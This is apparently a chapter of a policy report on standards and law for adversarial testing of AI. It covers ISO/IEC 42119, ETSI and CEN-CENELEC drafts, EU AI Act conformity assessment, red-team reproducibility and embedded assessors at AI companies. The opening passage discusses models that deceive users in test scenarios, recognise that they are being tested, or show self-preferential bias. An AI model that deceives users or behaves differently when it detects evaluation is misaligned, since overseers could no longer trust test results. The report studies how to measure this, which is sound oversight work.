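Since no one can yet make these tests fully convincing, a laboratory could report how often the model recognised them alongside its failure rate. Suppose a model deceives its user in 5 of 100 scenarios and shows signs of recognising the test in 29 of the others. Its failure rate is 5% across all the scenarios, or 7% (5 in 71) if the laboratory leaves out the 29. If the model would have failed all 29 had it not recognised them, the true rate would be 34%. With a maximum failure rate of 10%, the verdict depends on how the model would have behaved in those 29 scenarios, which the laboratory cannot check. To keep even the worst case within 10%, a certifier could accept at most five recognised scenarios alongside the five failures.

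Excluding scenarios that the model recognised as tests can skew the results, because those scenarios may be the most extreme ones. When Gupta and colleagues filtered out conversations that were unrealistic, invalid or recognised as tests, the measured rate of self-preferential bias rose slightly. That result covers one behaviour in one model, so a laboratory should not assume that filtering always has a small effect.

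Recognition is also hard to count consistently. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked their judge against 65 human-labelled conversations, but they had chosen only conversations that at least one judge had flagged, so the check could not reveal cases that every judge had missed.

The count also depends on how much of a model's reasoning the judges can read. In these tests, they saw Sonnet 4.6's full reasoning and summaries of Opus 4.8's, but sometimes saw no reasoning or summaries for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A developer that hides more of its model's reasoning may therefore report less recognition. A pass mark for stated recognition would then penalise developers that show more, unless every laboratory judged the same kind of record.

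## The AI testing standards being written and the laws that would use them

Before a certifier could rely on a jailbreak suite or a simulated workplace, someone would have to specify the judge, the number of attempts, the attack families and the pass mark. Standards bodies have begun writing such documents, and the European Union's AI Act would give some of them legal force. Those published by early December 2026 deal mostly with how to plan, organise and document testing, and none sets a pass mark for resistance to attack.

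### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

ISO and IEC are writing a series of standards on testing AI, numbered 42119. Part 2, an overview published in November 2025, applies existing software testing standards to AI. It describes a risk-based approach, in which testers list what could go wrong with the system and choose kinds of test to match (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers tests of both the data and the model, and explains how to record test plans and results.

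Two laboratories may both follow part 2 and still run different tests, though their reports should have much the same headings. When examining a bank's chatbot, for example, one laboratory might rank leaks of account data as the main risk and spend its time on hidden instructions in emails, while the other might worry most about bad advice on loans and write questions about loans.

Part 3 gives approaches and guidance for verification and validation, including mathematical proofs about software, simulation and evaluation. A second draft reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

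Part 7 is about red-teaming. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025 as a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses when a field is still developing or experts can't yet agree on a full standard. The scope of part 7 is "technology-agnostic guidance" on choosing objectives and attack routes, running the exercise and reporting the findings. Because guidance contains recommendations rather than requirements, a certifier could ask a red team to follow part 7 but would have little basis for rejecting a report that departed from it.

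Part 8, which Singapore proposed, comes closest to a test method. It covers generative AI systems that take text and return text. SmartCitiesWorld reports that it aims to make results more reproducible and comparable, and that experts discussed it at a meeting of the responsible committee in Singapore in April 2026. The proposal cites the government institutes' joint tests as examples of current practice.

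However, ISO/IEC describes part 8 as a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that will not set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. Two laboratories could therefore comply with it as proposed and still reach different results for the same system. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 1% of prompts and the certifier tolerates no harmful replies. A laboratory that sends 100 prompts will pass the chatbot 37% of the time, and one that sends 500 will pass it less than 1% of the time.

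The proposal limits red-teaming to attacks made through prompts, which excludes attacks such as poisoning the training data. That makes the task manageable, but a certificate based on part 8 would need to mention the limit. Parts 7 and 8 still seem to be at an early stage. In July, Luxembourg's standards office listed the series as under development (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026).

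### European and American texts

In December 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a security standard that covers generative AI among other systems. Woolslayer (2026) explains in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that it contains both mandatory and recommended provisions. Developers must test a system's security before release and treat a major update as in effect a new release. They are encouraged to use independent testers, and companies that deploy the system are expected to test it again. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells red-teaming, so he has a reason to stress these provisions.

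It is easy to check whether a developer has carried out security testing, but a developer could meet that requirement by spending an afternoon trying ten old jailbreaks. The requirement's effect therefore depends heavily on TS 104 216, a companion document on how to assess conformity with the standard. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described the document as still in development.

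ETSI has used this arrangement before, for household devices connected to the internet, writing one document with the requirements and another with a method for assessing them. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security says the second makes results comparable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. But that standard deals with elementary weaknesses that an assessor can check directly, such as every camera leaving the factory with the password "admin". Two assessors can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot resists manipulation.

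The AI Act relies mainly on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested to support a law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for ten, on subjects that include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The first to appear was EN 18286, on quality management. It changes little for testing, despite CEN-CENELEC's claim in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything", because it covers how a company governs, documents and maintains its AI systems.

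The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, matters more for red-teaming. It went out for public comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, the attacker's assumed knowledge, when to test again, red-teaming and acceptance criteria. These are the right topics for a test method, and the clause on the attacker's knowledge would supply part of a threat model.

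The chapter on testing is about four pages long, though. The clauses on red-teaming and acceptance criteria together fill less than a page (p. 39), which is too little to set pass marks for every kind of high-risk system, from exam graders to border controls. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft also lets a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) use another measure and justify it in its own documents.

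In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, issued a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It gives voluntary advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Like the international network's July 2026 guidance, it covers automated tests but not red-teaming.

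| Document | Status | Requirements | Test method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, overview | Published November 2025 | Yes, for planning and records | No, only kinds of test to choose from | No |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3, verification and validation | Approval stage since February 2026 | No, guidance | General approaches | No |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7, red-teaming | In development | No, guidance | General procedure | No |
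| ISO/IEC 42119-8, generative AI | In development | Yes | Partly, without quantities | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223, security | Published December 2025 | Yes | No, companion document in development | No |
| EN 18286, quality management | Published July 2026 | Yes, for the company | No | No |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Draft, due January 2027 | Yes | Partly, in about four pages | A short clause on acceptance criteria |
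| CAISI draft on benchmarks | Draft of January 2026 | No, voluntary practices | Partly, for benchmarks | No |

### Who assesses a system under the AI Act

The AI Act uses two lists to identify high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, such as those for medical devices, toys and lifts, and covers AI that is a safety component of such a product or is itself the product. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for both groups.

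| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. Most of the uses listed in Annex III don't require one. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own system against the Act, writes the technical documentation and signs a declaration. Nobody outside the company has to check the quality of its red-teaming before the system goes on sale.

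Harmonised standards reduce outside testing of biometric systems, because a provider that follows them in full may assess itself. Until the standards exist, the provider needs a notified body, which has to assess accuracy and robustness without an agreed European method. The biometric methods described earlier would help only a little, because the Act does not count a system as high-risk if its only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. That excludes most phone sensors and selfie apps.

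The amendment confirmed that adding a high-risk AI system to an Annex I product does not by itself trigger a third-party assessment. If the product's own law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards without one, the manufacturer can still do so, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that systems already on the market before the new dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Two authorities could easily disagree about whether a new system prompt or a replacement model counts as such a change, and neither "substantial" nor "significantly" specifies anything a laboratory can measure.

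### What a harmonised standard changes

A harmonised standard gains legal effect when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. From then on, authorities must presume that a system that complies with the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the system does not conform.

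EN 18286 is the only standard so far that gives companies a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Commission's decision granting this status took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The presumption covers Article 17, on quality management, but not Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. ETSI's security standard has no such status under the Act, although customers and auditors may still ask for it.

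Once the cybersecurity standard has this status, its vagueness can lead to disputes over test results. Suppose a company follows the standard, sets its own acceptance limit at a 5% attack success rate and measures 4%. A laboratory later tests the system for a national authority and reports 15%. In the invented trial of five laboratories, two results could differ by up to 15 points without anyone having made a mistake. The company can argue that the 11-point gap comes from the laboratory's choice of attacks, and without a measured reproducibility figure, the authority would struggle to rebut this.

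The authority could instead demonstrate one serious attack that works, but this would not prove a breach unless the harm was grave, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and prEN 18282 accepts that no provider can remove every risk. A precise test method would therefore help the authority at least as much as the company.

### The duty to attack the largest models

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since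 2 August 2026.

The law requires standardised protocols, but no standards body has finished writing any. The harmonised standards being written cover high-risk systems. Providers of large models can instead follow a voluntary code of practice. The Commission has endorsed the code, but following it gives no presumption of conformity. The code's safety chapter also asks providers to bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

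Nobody issues a certificate under Article 55. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can then demand fixes, restrict the model or take it off the market. Agreement between testers would matter at that point, because a provider facing a fine would compare the Office's results with its own. Both sides would want to know how much two competent teams' results normally differ, which nobody has measured for adversarial testing.

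### Why the texts take years

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, when ChatGPT was six months old.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards, for delivery by April 2025 |
| Spring 2025 | Standards bodies report delays; Commission moves the deadline to August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, aiming for the end of 2026 |
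| July 2026 | EN 18286 appears; the amendment postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | Commission gives EN 18286 legal effect |
| January 2027 | Planned publication of the cybersecurity standard |

The cybersecurity standard will have taken at least three years and eight months from the request. EN 18286 took about 11 weeks to go from publication to legal effect. If the cybersecurity standard takes as long to gain legal effect, companies will have it by the end of March 2027, eight months before the Annex III duties begin. The legislators fixed the dates, so the duties will begin even if the standard is late.

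Reaching consensus takes much of this time. The joint committee includes people from more than 20 countries, who represent companies, researchers, consumers and campaign groups. A presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay to the technical difficulty, the search for consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. Adam Leon Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, also describes heated disputes over working methods and participation rules.

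The measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) include a small drafting group to finish the six most delayed texts. Drafts can also skip the final formal vote, and comments from the public enquiry can wait for the next version, so an ambiguous instruction that a testing laboratory spots during the enquiry might remain in the published text. European fire laboratories found that such ambiguities caused disagreement, and they had to settle on common readings afterwards.

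Outsiders have also complained about how the standards are being developed. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission to ensure that the process is more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Pointing to a document that changes faster

A standard can refer to another document for some of what a laboratory needs. Under ISO and IEC rules, if the reference gives a date, only that edition applies. Otherwise, the latest edition applies, including any amendments. A standard with an undated reference therefore changes whenever the other document does, without anyone revising the standard itself.

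An AI standard could require laboratories to draw 1,000 attacks from the current edition of a public register of attack families. The standard could then stay the same for five years, while the register's owner added a family within weeks of a new attack. Each certificate would name the edition, such as "register of March 2028", so a buyer could see which attacks the laboratory had known about. The chip industry's list of attacks works much like this.

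Undated references face a legal obstacle in Europe. Companies that comply with a harmonised standard gain a legal advantage, so an undated reference would let the register's owner change the effect of EU law without approval from any public official. The Commission generally wants dated references for that reason. Dated references can delay updates, as with the EU's adoption of the chip list, where a new version took most of a year to become binding.

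The draft standard prEN 18282 takes neither course. It has no normative references, meaning that no other document is part of its requirements. Its examples of threats and vulnerabilities are in an informative annex, which is not binding, so a laboratory could ignore every example and still comply. The drafters could turn that annex into a separate list with its own editor.

ETSI is also exploring a different way to keep a certificate current. Its technical specification *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (January 2026) concerns assessment that auditors repeat while the system is in use. This accounts for changes in the product, but not for changes in attackers' methods if the auditors repeat the same attacks each time.

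### Accredited laboratories and private certificates

No laboratory is widely known to be accredited specifically for adversarial testing of AI. In principle, one already could be, because ISO/IEC 17025 allows accreditation for a laboratory's own method. But assessors would have trouble checking its results, because they usually use a proficiency test and no organiser runs one for AI red teams.

Accreditation has moved faster for company audits than for product assessments. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems. Two documents that might do the same for products were still under development in July 2026, according to Luxembourg's list: ISO/IEC 42007, on designing certification schemes for AI systems, and prEN 18285, on conformity assessment under the AI Act. A buyer who sees "accredited" on an AI certificate should therefore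 check what the accreditation covers, since it is more likely to concern management audits than red-teaming of products.

Private schemes have begun to fill the gap. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insuring them. Its requirements cover subjects including security, safety, reliability and data protection. To certify a company, an outside auditor checks its controls and testers attack its agent. The testing recurs while the certificate is valid, and the start-up revises the standard several times a year, far more often than ISO or CEN could.

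An insurer loses money if a certified agent causes expensive damage, so it has a reason to care whether the tests work. But it also earns money from customers who want to pass. An AIUC-1 certificate shows that a company has certain controls in place and that someone has attacked its agent recently, but not that another testing firm would have found the same weaknesses. The start-up could check this at modest cost by giving two firms the same agent and comparing their reports.

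### Standards now or later

People have argued about when to set standards since before these ones existed. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues wrote *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) when the AI Act was new and tests of general-purpose models had no agreed standards. They wanted standards but warned that rigid ones could be worse than none, because methods were changing quickly, models could gain abilities suddenly, and benchmarks lost value as their questions leaked into training data.

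Their remedy was a standing group of independent researchers, housed within one of the Act's advisory bodies, that would keep revising the standards. The group would promote tests that are sound on their own terms, predict behaviour outside the test, give consistent results when repeated, and are easy for other organisations to run.

Paskov and colleagues define reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which is narrower than laboratories need. Singapore and Korea deliberately wrote separate software for the same scenarios, and one model's score differed by 23 points between them. Sharing the code might well have removed that gap, but it would also have hidden how much the result depended on the code. For a certificate, the useful figure is how far two laboratories' results differ when each works from the written method. Paskov and colleagues accept that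 reproducibility may not suit every kind of evaluation, and ask evaluators to justify its absence.

The worry about freezing weak methods is strongest where a standard carries a legal presumption of conformity. A company that passes an outdated test can then cite the law in its defence, and the authorities have to prove that it doesn't comply. But three and a half years of drafting have not produced a stable method. Meanwhile, companies have had to choose their own tests, and lawmakers have postponed the law's deadlines because of the delay.

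Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to make outside testing compulsory without waiting for the methods to settle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes a law for the leading AI developers with mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to their own advantage.

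The proposed duty to admit outside testers requires very little agreement between testers. The attestations for Europe's banks, for example, confirm that a proper test took place and do not grade the result. The proposed power to block training requires far more agreement, because the government would have to say what finding justifies a block, and a developer would contest any finding that a second team could not repeat. Legislators could adopt the duty to admit testers now and use the tests to learn how much teams' results differ before attaching penalties to a score.

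The 90-day waiting period is also short for a thorough test. A European bank test includes about four weeks of research into likely attackers, followed by an attack phase of at least 12 weeks. A test that long would not fit unless the testers started before the model was finished.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly done this voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. The company compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

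OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access could solve problems that an outside laboratory cannot. Someone inside the company may be able to confirm which version of a model is under test, read its full reasoning, or look for signs inside the model that it has recognised a test. They can also learn of a change to the system before it makes an earlier result obsolete. However, the company influences what they can see, and either side can end a voluntary agreement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

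The arrangements do not yet show whether assessors agree with one another. METR works at both companies, which may help it compare them, but its work does not show how a different assessor would have judged either. OpenAI has four assessors, each with its own scope. If it had two of them study the same question on the same frozen model for the same number of weeks and report separately, it would produce the first estimate of how much expert teams with deep access differ. Outsiders could check the comparison only if redactions left the results intact.
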